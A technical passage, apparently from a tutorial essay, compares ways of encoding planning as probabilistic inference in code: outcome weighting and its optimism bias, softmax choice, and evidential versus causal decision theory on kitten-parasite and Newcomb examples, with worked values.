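  return path
})
```

Here `simulate` draws each move from the action prior and each result from `transition`. The hiker's walk has four possible runs:

| Run | Prior probability | Utility | Probability after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the hut | 50% | 5 | 11.9% |
| Right, then back left | 25% | 0 | 0.04% |
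| Right, then fails to cross the ice | 22.5% | 0 | 0.04% |
| Right, then reaches the summit | 2.5% | 10 | 88.1% |

The hiker now goes right 88% of the time. The weighting has also changed the distribution over chance events. In the weighted runs where she tries the ice, she gets across 99.96% of the time, though the true probability is 10%. The average utility of the weighted runs is 9.4. A real hiker who picked her moves with these probabilities would still cross the ice on only 10% of attempts, so her average utility would be about 1.5, compared with 4.9 for the hiker who plans with `agent` and `expUtility`.

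Levine analyses this problem for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. His model gives each time step a true-or-false variable, which is true with probability exp(reward), and conditions on all of them being true. (The rewards have to be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but subtracting the largest reward from all of them guarantees that.) The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to its ordinary probability times the exponential of its total reward, as in the flat program. Working back from the last step, the score of an action is

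Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log of the mean of exp(V(s′)),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and V is the value of a state. A standard planner would use the mean of V(s′) itself. Levine notes that in his formula a single very good next state can dominate the score, even if other next states are likely and extremely bad.

His explanation is that conditioning on success also changes the probabilities of chance events. The agent behaves as if it had some control over these events, subject to a penalty that depends on how far it moves them from their true probabilities. For the hiker, assuming that the ice will hold carries a penalty of log 10, about 2.3. The summit is worth 10, so crossing scores 7.7, the same score that outcome weighting gave the 10% gamble. In real control problems the agent has no such control over chance, and Levine warns that the resulting policies can end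 disastrously.

Levine addresses this by holding chance events at their true probabilities and letting only the choice of actions depart from the prior. Of the trajectory distributions that satisfy this restriction, the method picks the one closest to the conditioned distribution. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the nearest member of a simpler family. An action's score becomes r(s, a) plus the mean of V(s′), and the log of a mean of exponentials is now used only to average over the agent's own actions. Levine admits that departing from plain conditioning is "a bit unsatisfying".

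The nested program avoids this problem because the outer `factor` cannot reweight draws inside the inner `Infer`, just as conditioning inside the widget tester did not change the probabilities of the thresholds. Each call to `expUtility` returns a number that the inner `Infer` computed with the true probabilities. On the hiker's path, Levine's corrected method with equal action priors goes left 98.8% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the recursion. The difference arises because Levine's value for square 2 also includes a penalty for departing from the action prior at that square, which lowers the value from 0.73 to 0.62.

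Tolpin and Dobkin find a version of the same error in a published model of a thief planning a route through city streets to avoid a sheriff. To save computation, each planner conditioned on one sampled guess about the other. They reduce the problem to Alice and Bob each choosing between two bars. Alice now gets 1 for avoiding Bob and 0 for meeting him, and Bob goes to the first bar 55% of the time. Her best policy is to always go to the second bar, for an average reward of 0.55. The method instead sends her there 55% of the time and assigns her a reward of 1, as if she could always choose the bar Bob had not.

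Work from 2026 still treats this optimism as the main hazard of the approach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives the same optimistic score and calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the bias similarly, and also describes an entropy term from earlier work that, when added, makes the inference maximise expected reward again.

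Optimism is sometimes useful. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) studies teams in which each member sees only part of the situation. A common method improves the members' policies one at a time, and it can get stuck when no member can do better by changing policy alone. The paper maximises the mean of an exponentiated return, because giving more weight to the best outcomes can get the team past such points. An agent that instead minimises this mean, with a negative coefficient in the exponent, avoids risk.

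Exponential weighting is not a good general rule for exploring. For a normally distributed reward with mean m and variance v, the score at α = 1 is m + v/2, so the agent favors a noisy option even when there is nothing left to learn about it. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) separates the drift of an option's average reward from the noise in each reward, and derives one planner from each of two ways of converting rewards into success probabilities. The exponential version has simpler mathematics but does not make a distinction that the paper's theorems require of an optimal exploration bonus. The paper's main method uses a bounded, S-shaped function instead.

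### Reasons for the softmax rule

Even with the inner call in place, a softmax planner sometimes picks an action it has just computed to be worse than another. An agent that always takes the best-scoring action is easy to write, so modellers need a reason to prefer the softmax planner.

The usual reason for using the softmax rule is that people make mistakes. Evans and colleagues want to infer people's preferences from their choices, and the rule is a simple model of these mistakes, which psychologists have tested against human choices. It also makes mistakes that lose a lot of expected utility rarer than those that lose little. In the hiking example, a fairly noisy Alice might wander on a safe path but would rarely step off the hill.

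This supports softmax as a description of random error, such as misjudging where a sound came from, but less so as a description of errors that follow a pattern. Evans and colleagues give the example of Fred, who smokes every day, knows the risks and has tried several times to quit. Random noise cannot explain why he errs in the same direction each time, and a high noise level would wrongly predict that he also chooses erratically in other parts of his life.

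A different justification treats precise choice as costly. Let C be any set of choice probabilities, and score it by

Σ C(a) × EU(a) − (1/α) × Σ C(a) × log(C(a) / P(a)).

The first sum is the agent's expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's choices have moved from the action prior, and 1/α is the penalty per unit of divergence. The softmax probabilities maximise this score. If C* is the softmax distribution and Z is the denominator in its formula, then the score of any distribution C is log Z minus the divergence of C from C*, all divided by α. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so C* has the highest score.

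In the lottery, always taking the sure 5 yields 5 minus a penalty of 0.693, or 4.307. The softmax planner yields about 4.928 minus a penalty of 0.603, or 4.325. On this reading, the 2% of choices that go to the gamble are not mistakes, because eliminating them would raise the penalty by more than it raised expected utility. This makes sense for an agent with strong habits or limited attention. It is less convincing as an account of the effort of thinking, because the program computes the exact expected utility of every action before it randomises, and so does no less work than an agent that takes the best one.

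Softmax also makes inference easier. If an agent always chose the best action, one odd choice would have probability zero and would rule out the true utilities. Under softmax, every choice has some probability, which changes smoothly with the utilities. In an exercise in *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, Tom chooses between two restaurants a few dozen times and picks the French one all but three times. If Tom never made errors, he could produce this record only if the two restaurants had equal utility. With the utilities as given, the softmax planner fits the record best at α of about 1.2. Convenience is a good reason to use softmax in data analysis, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

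Tolpin and Dobkin doubt that random choice is always an error, and they reject the whole framing. Declaring softmax choice optimal would treat the exponential formula as a law of nature and assume rewards that can be observed only through the choices the formula is supposed to explain.

Tolpin and Dobkin instead model Alice's wish to meet Bob as the probability that she would go to the bar he was heading for if she knew his plans and otherwise had no preference between the bars. Suppose this probability is 0.9. The program draws Alice's bar from her usual habits, then draws Bob's bar to match hers with probability 0.9. Because Alice cannot know where Bob will be, the program conditions on her forecast of his location, a distribution with 55% on the first bar. Tolpin and Dobkin call this stochastic conditioning. Each run's weight is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to Bob's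 possible locations, with the forecast probabilities as exponents.

The method's geometric mean averages the logarithms and then exponentiates, the same order the softmax planner uses. Its choice probabilities are identical to those of a softmax planner with a reward of log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, for meeting Bob and a reward difference of log(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, between the bars. Alice then goes to the first bar 60% of the time. Tolpin and Dobkin infer that the probabilities are more basic and that rewards are an indirect way to write them down. They conjecture that all preferences work this way, and that maximising reward only approximates a distribution of good behaviour.

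Since the two formulas agree, we cannot tell from a record of choices which reading is right. The difference matters when someone uses the model to give advice. Alice should be told to stop spending 40% of her evenings at the second bar if those visits are errors, but she should carry on if they are part of what she wants. Tolpin and Dobkin's reading seems more natural for bars and breakfasts, but it is hard to believe for the lottery, because few people would say they wanted to give up a sure 5 on 2% of occasions for a one-in-ten chance of 10.

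*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It infers a distribution over complete deterministic policies, without attaching a success variable to each trajectory or adding an entropy bonus, and interprets the size of the rewards as uncertainty about the agent's preferences. The distribution is spread out when rewards are small and concentrates on nearly one policy when they are large. The agent acts by drawing a policy from this distribution, so its randomness represents uncertainty about its goals rather than mistakes in pursuing them.

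## Which decision theory the code follows

Every agent in the last two sections evaluates an action by calling `transition(state, action)`, so whether it follows EDT or CDT depends on how the programmer connects the action to the rest of the program. The softmax rule and the rescaling of utilities do not affect this, since they work with any probabilities.

In `chooseAction`, the weight of an action after conditioning is P(a) × P(G | a). The second factor is the probability of success among the runs that drew action a, which is the quantity EDT uses. But CDT leads to the same choice of button here. The program draws Sally's action independently of everything else, so both theories give her a 90% chance of a cookie if she presses b.

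### Conditioning on an independent draw

Let h stand for the hidden state, meaning everything random in the program that the action does not affect. The program draws h with probability P(h), the action with probability P(a), and the outcome with probability P(o | h, a). The proof that conditioning on the action gives the same result as setting it from outside takes three lines:

- Conditioning on a gives P(o | a) = Σ P(h) × P(a) × P(o | h, a) / P(a), summing over h.
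- P(a) cancels, which leaves Σ P(h) × P(o | h, a).
- Setting a from outside removes the factor P(a) at the start, which leaves the same sum.

*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) explains why programmers need such a variable. A low barometer reading is evidence of a storm, but squeezing a barometer until it shows the same reading is not, so simply conditioning on the reading gives the wrong answer for the squeeze. The paper describes an "engineering solution" of adding the person squeezing it to the model as a variable and conditioning on that variable. Influence diagrams work this way, and so does the line `sample(actionPrior)`.

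Philosophers have used the same device to reconcile the two theories. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes an agent who maximises conditional expected utility, as EDT requires, but conditions on an intervention instead of the act. An intervention is an independent cause that fixes what the agent does. Learning of it gives her no evidence about anything the act does not affect, so she reaches CDT's verdicts. Stern credits the point to Meek and Glymour.

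The textbook agent is therefore evidential in form, and its answers match CDT's until something else in the program is correlated with the action. One changed line is enough to create such a correlation. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use an example with the same structure as the smoking lesion, with a parasite in place of the gene and petting a kitten in place of smoking. The parasite costs its host 10 and petting is worth 1. Half the population is infected, and 80% of infected people pet the kitten, compared with 20% of healthy people. Rescaling the utilities, which run from −10 to 1, gives this program:

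```
var utility = function(parasite, pets) {
  return (pets ? 1 : 0) - (parasite ? 10 : 0)
}

Infer(function() {
  var parasite = flip(0.5)
  var pets = flip(0.5)
  condition(flip((utility(parasite, pets) + 10) / 11))
  return pets
})
```

Enumerating the four combinations of parasite and petting gives petting a probability of 6/11, or 55%. If the programmer replaces the second `flip(0.5)` with `flip(parasite ? 0.8 : 0.2)`, to match how people behave, the probability falls to 3/11, or 27%. The overall chance of drawing petting is one half in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the correlation between parasite and petting.

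Two independent draws can also become correlated if the program conditions on something that both of them influence. In Stern's example, Fiona gets food poisoning after eating lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers. Learning that lunch was safe then makes it more likely that dinner was contaminated. Conditioning on a fact that depends on both the action and the hidden state correlates them in the same way, so the three-line proof no longer applies.

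The assumed success is such a fact, and it distorts the chance of a parasite much as it distorted the hiker's chance of crossing the ice. If the first version of the kitten program also returned `parasite`, the value would be true in fewer than 5% of the weighted runs, although the true rate is 50%. This doesn't affect the choice of action, because each action's weight still comes from the independent draws.

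The action prior also makes conditioning possible. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that if an agent's model of the world is accurate enough to predict its choice, every other action has probability zero, and conditioning on it is undefined. Uncertainty about the action solves this, but the source of the uncertainty matters. In their example, an agent almost always takes a suboptimal action and takes the best one only when cosmic rays have hit it. Suppose, for illustration, that the usual action is worth 5 and the best one 10, and that cosmic rays damage the agent one time in a thousand, which reduces the value by 8. Conditioning on the best action makes damage certain, so that action scores 2 and the agent avoids it. The same action scores 9.99 if it is set from outside or drawn from a separate prior that is independent of damage.

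### Three ways to write the expectation

A programmer can pass the action as an argument to a simulator that draws the hidden state from its prior:

```
var byArgument = function(pets) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var parasite = flip(0.5)
    return utility(parasite, pets)
  }))
}
```

This gives −4 for petting and −5 for refusing. The belief about the parasite is 50% in both cases, so petting is better by one point, as CDT says. The programmer can instead draw the action inside the model and condition on its value:

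```
var byAction = function(pets) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var parasite = flip(0.5)
    var drawn = flip(parasite ? 0.8 : 0.2)
    condition(drawn === pets)
    return utility(parasite, drawn)
  }))
}
```

Petting now has an evidential value of −7 and refusing −2, because 80% of the runs that satisfy `condition(drawn === true)` contain a parasite. Leike and Everitt obtain the same four numbers from Python functions they wrote to accompany the paper.

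The last option is to condition on a policy. This requires a situation in which the agent might observe different things, so suppose that a kitten turns up only half the time, whether or not she has the parasite. Her policy is what she would do if one turned up.

```
var byPolicy = function(petsIfKitten) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var parasite = flip(0.5)
    var kitten = flip(0.5)
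    var habit = flip(parasite ? 0.8 : 0.2)
    condition(habit === petsIfKitten)
    return utility(parasite, kitten && habit)
  }))
}
```

The policy of petting scores −7.5 and the policy of refusing scores −2. All three functions in the table include the pleasure of petting the kitten but differ in which correlations they keep.

| Function | Correlation with the parasite that it keeps | Chance of parasite after petting or refusing | Chance of parasite if no kitten comes | Choice |
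|---|---|---|---|---|
| `byArgument` | None | 50% or 50% | 50% | Pet |
| `byAction` | The action she takes | 80% or 20% | 50% | Refuse |
| `byPolicy` | What she would do if a kitten came | 80% or 20% | 80% or 20%, depending on the policy | Refuse |

The fourth column matters if she can also buy a cure for 4 when no kitten comes. If she has a 50% chance of having the parasite, the cure is worth buying, because going without it costs 5 on average. An agent who uses `byPolicy` and has resolved to refuse kittens thinks her chance is only 20%, so she doesn't buy it. Someone who thinks that refusing a kitten is good news about her health needs to explain why a settled intention to refuse one would not also be good news, even when no kitten appears.

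Passing the action as an argument does not by itself make an agent causal. If the programmer writes `flip(pets ? 0.8 : 0.2)` for the parasite in `byArgument`, the function returns −7 and −2, the evidential values. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Savage's formulation of decision theory, which starts from a function that takes an action and returns a distribution over outcomes. That function can use causal or evidential probabilities, and the expected utility formula does not determine which.

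`transition` is a function of this type. Modelers usually draw hidden facts from their priors and compute the action's effects from them, which gives CDT's answers.

A program's joint distribution does not settle the question either. Two programs can give every combination of parasite and petting the same probability, even though one draws the parasite first and the other draws the petting first. Conditioning on petting gives the same answer in both. Setting the petting from outside leaves the chance of a parasite at 50% in the first program but makes it 80% in the second. For CDT, the programmer has to write the draws in causal order, and she cannot work out that order from the probabilities alone. Everitt and colleagues note that the modeller must decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and that nobody has a general principle for doing so.

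In a related objection to CDT, Soares and Fallenstein argue that it is unclear how to build a causal model in which the agent's action is a single node, because a sufficiently detailed model would contain transistors or neurons instead. This is a serious problem for a theory of ideal choice, but less of one for someone writing a short program, who decides what the variables are. The kitten program also has an obvious causal order.

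### What authors claim about their own programs

Di Lavore and Román (2023) make the most explicit claim. Their paper, *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, sets out to formalise EDT using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose. They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which boxes are random processes and wires carry values. Their rules distinguish copying the result of one coin toss (a shared draw) from tossing twice (two fresh draws). They also include an operation that compares two values and fails unless they are equal, which serves the same purpose as `condition`. In these terms, EDT recommends the action that gives the highest average utility when one observes it as the agent's output and renormalises.

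The Haskell code for Newcomb's problem draws an action at random, conditions on it being equal to a candidate action, and returns the outcome. A separate function picks the candidate with the highest expected value. Together, these steps are `byAction` followed by taking the maximum.

The claim seems right for a single choice with finitely many outcomes, because the average Di Lavore and Román compute is the definition of evidential expected utility. Everitt and colleagues had already given formulas for the same quantity in 2015, so the new part is the algebra. Usefully, it lets Di Lavore and Román simplify a diagram by fixed rules before computing anything. They leave a full comparison with other theories, including the use of interventions, to future work, and acknowledge that evidential decision theory needs careful modelling in the smoking lesion problem.

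They also give an example of conditioning on a policy. A merchant wants to escape Death, who knows what type of person the merchant is and goes to the city where he expects to find him. The program draws the merchant from three equally common types: one always flees, one always stays, and one tosses a coin that Death cannot predict. It then conditions on the merchant's strategy, much as `byPolicy` conditions on a habit. EDT recommends tossing the coin, because the other two types always meet Death.

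Language designers and textbook writers have said less about the question. What appears to be the source text of *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, in a dataset from StampyAI, has the hidden comment "address evidential vs causal decision theory?" next to the introduction of planning as inference. The visible text has readers imagine observing the outcome they prefer and infer the action "that caused this consequence". This describes an evidential calculation in causal terms. The mismatch doesn't matter in the book's example, because Tom's action is an independent draw.

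Tolpin and Dobkin criticize conditioning on success because of how the program turns the probability of a meeting into a choice, which is a separate question from whether it follows EDT or CDT. Alice's bar and Bob's bar are independent draws, so she has a 55% chance of meeting him at the first bar under both theories. Tolpin and Dobkin's review of earlier work covers reinforcement learning, control theory and games, but not the difference between evidential and causal reasoning.

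### Several decisions in a row

When an agent acts more than once, there is a further question about whether her later actions count as evidence now. Everitt and colleagues define three rules that answer it differently. All of them compute the value of a next action a, after a given past, by the same recursion:

V(past, a) = Σ P(e) × (u(e) + V(past, a, e, next action)), summing over the observations e that might follow.

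Here u(e) is the utility that comes with the observation, and the policy supplies the next action. The rules differ in the probability they use for e:

| Rule | Probability of the next observation |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e given past, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e given past, a, and the policy's later actions) |
| Causal | P(e given past, with a set from outside) |

A policy-causal rule, which would also set the later actions from outside, is the same as the causal rule. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting the later actions does not change the probability of the next observation, because an action set from outside is not evidence about what came before it. They also prove that the action-evidential and causal rules can give the next observation different probabilities only because the action-evidential rule uses the action a to update the belief about the hidden state and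 the causal rule does not. If nothing is hidden, as on the hiker's path, the two rules are the same.

The policy-evidential rule can still differ in that case, because a later action may be evidence about the observation before it. For each rule, Everitt and colleagues look for a policy that the agent would still want to follow at every later step.

Their example on which the rules differ adds a doctor to the kitten problem. The agent can pay 4 at the start to have the doctor remove any parasite. If she doesn't, and she has the parasite, there is an 80% chance that she falls ill immediately. Otherwise she meets a kitten and decides whether to pet it, with the same probabilities and utilities as before. Leike and Everitt's code gives these values, rounded here:

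| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| No doctor, pet the kitten | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.40 |
| No doctor, refuse the kitten | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5 |

An agent using the action-evidential or causal rule sees the doctor, but one using the policy-evidential rule does not. Under the action-evidential rule, the chance of falling ill immediately is 40%. The policy-evidential rule also conditions on her later refusal to pet the kitten, which lowers the chance to 32%, too low for seeing the doctor to seem worthwhile.

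Everitt and colleagues attribute this result to the agent treating what she would do with a kitten as evidence that she is healthy. The calculation also depends on their model's requirement that every history have two actions. An agent who has already fallen ill therefore takes a second, meaningless action, with probability one half for each option. Conditioning on the policy discards the runs in which this action does not match the policy, which removes half of the runs in which she fell ill.

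With a single forced action, which has probability 1, the calculated chance of falling ill rises to 49% and the plan's value falls to −5.12, so this agent also sees the doctor. Splitting or merging equivalent options should not change whether someone seeks treatment.

The function `byPolicy` fits the verbal explanation better. It draws the agent's habit once, before the kitten might appear, and conditions on it in every run. In the doctor problem, it gives the agent who would refuse a kitten a 20% chance of having the parasite and values her plan at −2. She therefore skips the doctor however the programmer treats the meaningless action. So the paper's verdict holds if a policy is a fact about the agent, but not if conditioning on a policy only means checking the actions she happens to take.

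Everitt and colleagues discuss a related worry that an agent might make rain less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rains. They reply that most such plans fail because the agent would not want to carry them out once it was raining. Their reply does not help with the meaningless action, because there the agent has no better option to switch to.

Delaying a cost can also change what an agent following the causal rule chooses. In this recursion, even a causal agent treats her past actions as evidence about the hidden state, and the value of her first action depends on the beliefs she will hold after taking it. Suppose that she can pet the kitten now and that any illness from the parasite comes one step later. After petting, she will believe there is an 80% chance that she has the parasite, so the rule values petting at 1 − 8 = −7 and refusing at −2. She refuses, although she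 would pet the kitten in the original problem, where the illness came at the same time. The two-step examples in the paper do not show this, because the first action in each has the same probability in every hidden state.

A causal decision theorist who plans both steps now would keep the chance of a parasite at 50% and value petting at −4 and refusing at −5. A programmer can get these values by sampling whether there is a parasite once at the start, passing every action in as an argument, and conditioning only on what the agent observes.

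## Newcomb's problem with the prediction's accuracy written as a condition

Di Lavore and Román give a complete program for Newcomb's problem. In their version the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 1,000 or nothing. Translated from Haskell into WebPPL, with a short function for the payoffs, it reads:

```
var payoff = function(action, prediction) {
  return (prediction === 'one' ? 1000 : 0) + (action === 'both' ? 1 : 0)
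}

var newcomb = function(x) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(['one', 'both'])
    var prediction = uniformDraw(['one', 'both'])
    condition(action === prediction)
    condition(action === x)
    return payoff(action, prediction)
  }))
}
```

The first line inside `Infer` draws an action, with probability one half for each. The second draws a prediction in the same way and independently, so at this point the predictor is no better than a coin. The third line discards every run in which the prediction is wrong, and this is all that makes the predictor reliable. The fourth keeps only the runs in which the agent took the candidate action `x`, and the last returns what she wins. For the candidate `'one'`, the four possible runs go as follows:

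| Action | Prediction | Probability | Prediction agrees? | Action is `'one'`? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 1/4 | Yes | Yes | 1,000 |
| One box | Both | 1/4 | No | | |
| Both | One box | 1/4 | No | | |
| Both | Both | 1/4 | Yes | No | |

Only the first run remains, so one-boxing is worth 1,000. For the candidate `'both'`, only the last run remains, and it pays 1. The program therefore returns one-boxing.

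The surviving run had a probability of 1/4, and `Infer` divides by this before `expectation` takes the average. The Haskell version also normalises before averaging. Without this step, an agent whose prior probability of one-boxing was 1 in 2,000 would score one-boxing at 0.25 and two-boxing at about 0.50, so she would take both boxes only because her prior favoured it. After normalising, the scores are 1,000 and 1 for any prior that gives both actions some probability.

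### What the category theory adds

Running this program in WebPPL requires no category theory. Di Lavore and Román contribute an algebra in which the `condition` lines have their own meaning.

Markov categories, an existing algebra of random processes, require every process to produce a result with probability 1, which rules out conditioning. A test of whether two values are equal has no output apart from success or failure, and the only process without an output in a Markov category is the one that discards its inputs. This algebra can describe the agent and the predictor, but it cannot express the condition that the prediction was correct. A second algebra, for functions that may fail on some inputs, has equality tests but no randomness. Di Lavore and Román combine the two into partial Markov categories, where a process can be random and can also fail. When a run fails a test, its probability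 is removed, and the remaining total is the probability that all the observations hold, which is 1/4 in the program above.

They then describe a general decision problem with three processes. The environment produces a hidden state and an observation for the agent. The agent chooses an action based on that observation. The last process checks that the action is compatible with the hidden state and computes the utility.

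Equality tests are a problem for continuous quantities because the probability that a measurement equals one exact number is zero, which leaves nothing to normalise. Di Lavore and Román avoid this by adding exact observations to the algebra as new symbols, and they prove that one can compute with these symbols using ordinary conditional distributions.

In *Partial Markov Categories*, the extended version of the paper, Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025) attribute the apparent paradoxes of probability, including Newcomb's problem, to information that the usual notation leaves implicit. In their example, one of three prisoners will be pardoned and the other two executed. Prisoner A asks the warden to name someone who will be executed, and the warden names B. If the warden never lies, never names A, and chooses at random between B and C when A is to be pardoned, then A's chance of a pardon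 is still 1/3 and C's has risen to 2/3.

Stating the warden's rule settles the prisoners' problem. Newcomb's problem is harder to settle this way, because followers of EDT and CDT can agree on every probability in a program and still disagree about which probabilities should guide the choice.

### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

To give the predictor an accuracy r, the programmer can replace the agreement test with a softer one:

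```
condition(flip(action === prediction ? r : 1 - r))
```

This keeps a run with a correct prediction with probability r and a run with a mistaken one with probability 1 − r. Setting r to 1 gives back the original program. The values of the two actions are now

one box: r × 1000 + (1 − r) × 0 = 1000r

both boxes: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 1001 = 1001 − 1000r.

One-boxing is better when r is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin. At r = 0.9 the values are 900 and 101. For a small prize s and a large prize L, the threshold is 1/2 + s/(2L), which depends only on the ratio of the prizes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use $1,000 and $1,000,000, so their threshold is the same. With their predictor, which is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. (One passage of their paper gives the first figure as $999,000,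 which looks like a slip.)

The softer line produces an accuracy of r only because the program gives the two predictions equal prior probabilities. Suppose the predictor's prior probability of forecasting one box is 10%. At r = 0.9, a run with a correct forecast of one-boxing then has weight 0.1 × 0.9, the same as a run with a mistaken forecast, 0.9 × 0.1. The predictor is therefore right about one-boxers only half the time, although it is right about two-boxers 99% of the time. One-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, 500 against 13. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, two-boxing has the higher payoff, 1.01 against 0.90. A programmer who wants the stated accuracy for both kinds of agent should omit the condition and draw the prediction from the action, or from something that determines the action.

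### Why this program cannot follow CDT

CDT recommends taking both boxes at any accuracy. In the kitten program, replacing the line that draws the action with a fixed value gave CDT's answer, but the same change does not work here. The following calculation is not in the paper. If `action` is set to `'one'` and the agreement line is kept, then at r = 0.9 the runs in which the prediction is also `'one'` keep nine times as much weight as the others. The box is therefore full with probability 0.9, and the value is 900. Setting `action` to `'both'` gives 101. These are the same as the evidential values.

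This is because a `condition` has no direction, and the action has no causes in this program for an intervention to remove. The action and the prediction are correlated because the program conditions on a test that depends on both, just as the meals became correlated once Fiona knew she had food poisoning. Read literally, the program describes a referee who waits until the agent has chosen and then cancels most of the games in which the predictor was wrong. Under that rule, taking one box would make the opaque box more likely to be full in any game that wasn't cancelled. CDT's argument for taking both boxes depends on the prediction being settled before the choice, which the program doesn't represent.

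To represent it, the programmer has to write the predictor as a process that runs before the choice. Here the agent has a disposition, which the predictor reads imperfectly:

```
var newcombEarlier = function(x, r) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var disposition = uniformDraw(['one', 'both'])
    var prediction = flip(r) ? disposition : other(disposition)
    var action = disposition
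    condition(action === x)
    return payoff(action, prediction)
  }))
}
```

The function `other` returns the option that it was not given. To set the action from outside, one changes the line `var action = disposition` to `var action = x`. The two encodings compare as follows at r = 0.9:

| Encoding | Conditioning on the action (one box, both) | Setting the action from outside (one box, both) |
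|---|---|---|
| Agreement as a condition | 900, 101 | 900, 101 |
| Prediction drawn from a disposition | 900, 101 | 500, 501 |

In the second encoding, the box is full half the time whichever way the agent's action is set, so taking both boxes is better by exactly 1. A different prior on dispositions changes the box's expected value of 500 but not this difference. As with the two ways of ordering parasite and petting, both programs have the same joint distribution and differ only in their causal values.

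### Betting on the predictor's mistake

A programmer can also get two-boxing by accident. All the programs above average the payoffs before comparing actions. Suppose the programmer uses outcome weighting instead, which removes the candidate `x`, keeps the soft agreement line, adds `factor(alpha * payoff(action, prediction))` and returns the action. This calculation isn't in the paper either. At r = 0.9, and leaving out constants that all four runs share, the weights are:

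| Action | Prediction | Payoff | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Right | 1,000 | 0.9 × exp(1000α) |
| One box | Wrong | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | Right | 1 | 0.9 × exp(α) |
| Both | Wrong | 1,001 | 0.1 × exp(1001α) |

Unless α is tiny, the two runs with a full box have nearly all the weight, so the probability of taking one box is close to 9 / (9 + exp(α)). It is 77% at α = 1, 31% at α = 3 and 6% at α = 5. The agent is more likely to take both boxes than one once α exceeds ln 9, about 2.2. A softmax planner that uses the expected payoffs, 900 for one box and 101 for both, takes one box 99.97% of the time even at α = 0.01, and this probability rises with α.

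At high α, the outcome-weighted agent takes both boxes because a run with a payoff of 1,001 outweighs a run with 1,000 by more than the nine-to-one odds against it. A payoff of 1,001 is possible only if the predictor wrongly expected one-boxing. From its output alone, the program might appear to follow CDT, but making the predictor more accurate can distinguish the two. The outcome-weighted agent switches to two-boxing at α = ln(r / (1 − r)), where r is the predictor's accuracy. This threshold is 4.6 for a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and with a perfect predictor the agent never switches, whereas a causal agent takes both boxes at every accuracy.

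### When both boxes are transparent

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. According to Di Lavore and Román, EDT still recommends taking one box, by the same reasoning as before. Yudkowsky and Soares say it recommends taking both. Both calculations are correct, but they condition on different things.

In Di Lavore and Román's model, the agent's observation is an input to her choice, and the program conditions only on her action. In the runs where the prediction is correct, she gets 1,000 if she takes one box, because it is full, and 1 if she takes both. The calculation never uses her observation that the box is full.

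Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT as choosing the action with the highest expected utility given the action and everything the agent has observed. If the agent sees a full box, this definition requires adding `condition(prediction === 'one')` to the program, since a full box reveals the prediction. With r = 0.9, one-boxing is then worth 1,000 and two-boxing 1,001. If the agent sees an empty box, the values are 0 and 1. The predictor's accuracy no longer affects the values, because it mattered only as evidence about what was in the box.

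With a perfect predictor, the extra line makes the program fail. No run contains a full box, a correct prediction and an agent who takes both boxes, so two-boxing has probability zero and there is nothing to normalise. WebPPL stops with an error, and the Haskell version would divide by zero. The action prior of one half prevented this in the opaque version, but here the agreement condition removes every run where the agent two-boxes with a full box, whatever the prior is.

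Yudkowsky and Soares leave out any action that has probability zero. Under this convention, an evidential agent facing a full box takes both boxes when the predictor is 99.9999% accurate, but takes one box at 100% accuracy because that is the only option left to consider. They reach their verdict by assuming that the agent gives two-boxing some probability above zero. This seems the better approach, since a theory of choice should not depend on whether the predictor makes one mistake in a million or none.

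The two papers would be closer if the agent chose a policy, which here means an action for a full box and an action for an empty one. The values of the four possible policies depend on exactly what the predictor predicts, even if it is never wrong. Di Lavore and Román's condition requires only that the prediction match what the agent does. Drescher's predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and fills the box if it forecasts that she would take only that one.

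| Policy | Prediction has to match what she does | Predictor forecasts her choice at a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | 500.5 | 1,000 |
| Always take both | 1 | 1 |
| Both if full, one if empty | Undefined | 0 |

The policy in the second row makes either prediction come true. If the predictor expects one-boxing, the agent sees a full box and takes one; if it expects two-boxing, she sees an empty box and takes both. The matching condition does not determine which happens, so the program divides the probability according to the prior on predictions. No prediction can match the last policy, so the condition discards every run. Neither problem arises under Drescher's rule. If the accuracy under that rule is lowered to 90%, the second policy becomes the best, at 900.1, because it also collects the 1 when the predictor makes a mistake.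 Under either rule, an agent choosing a policy before she looks would plan to take one box if it was full.

Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT. An evidential agent would commit in advance to leaving the small prize, but once she sees the full box, she takes the small prize too. At 90% accuracy, an agent who knows that she will take both boxes after looking expects 101, and a blindfolded one expects 900, so she would pay up to 799 for a blindfold. They find it alarming that a rational agent could expect to be harmed by learning something true. A defender of the ordinary theory can answer that the money is already there when she sees it, and leaving the 1 behind will not add to it.

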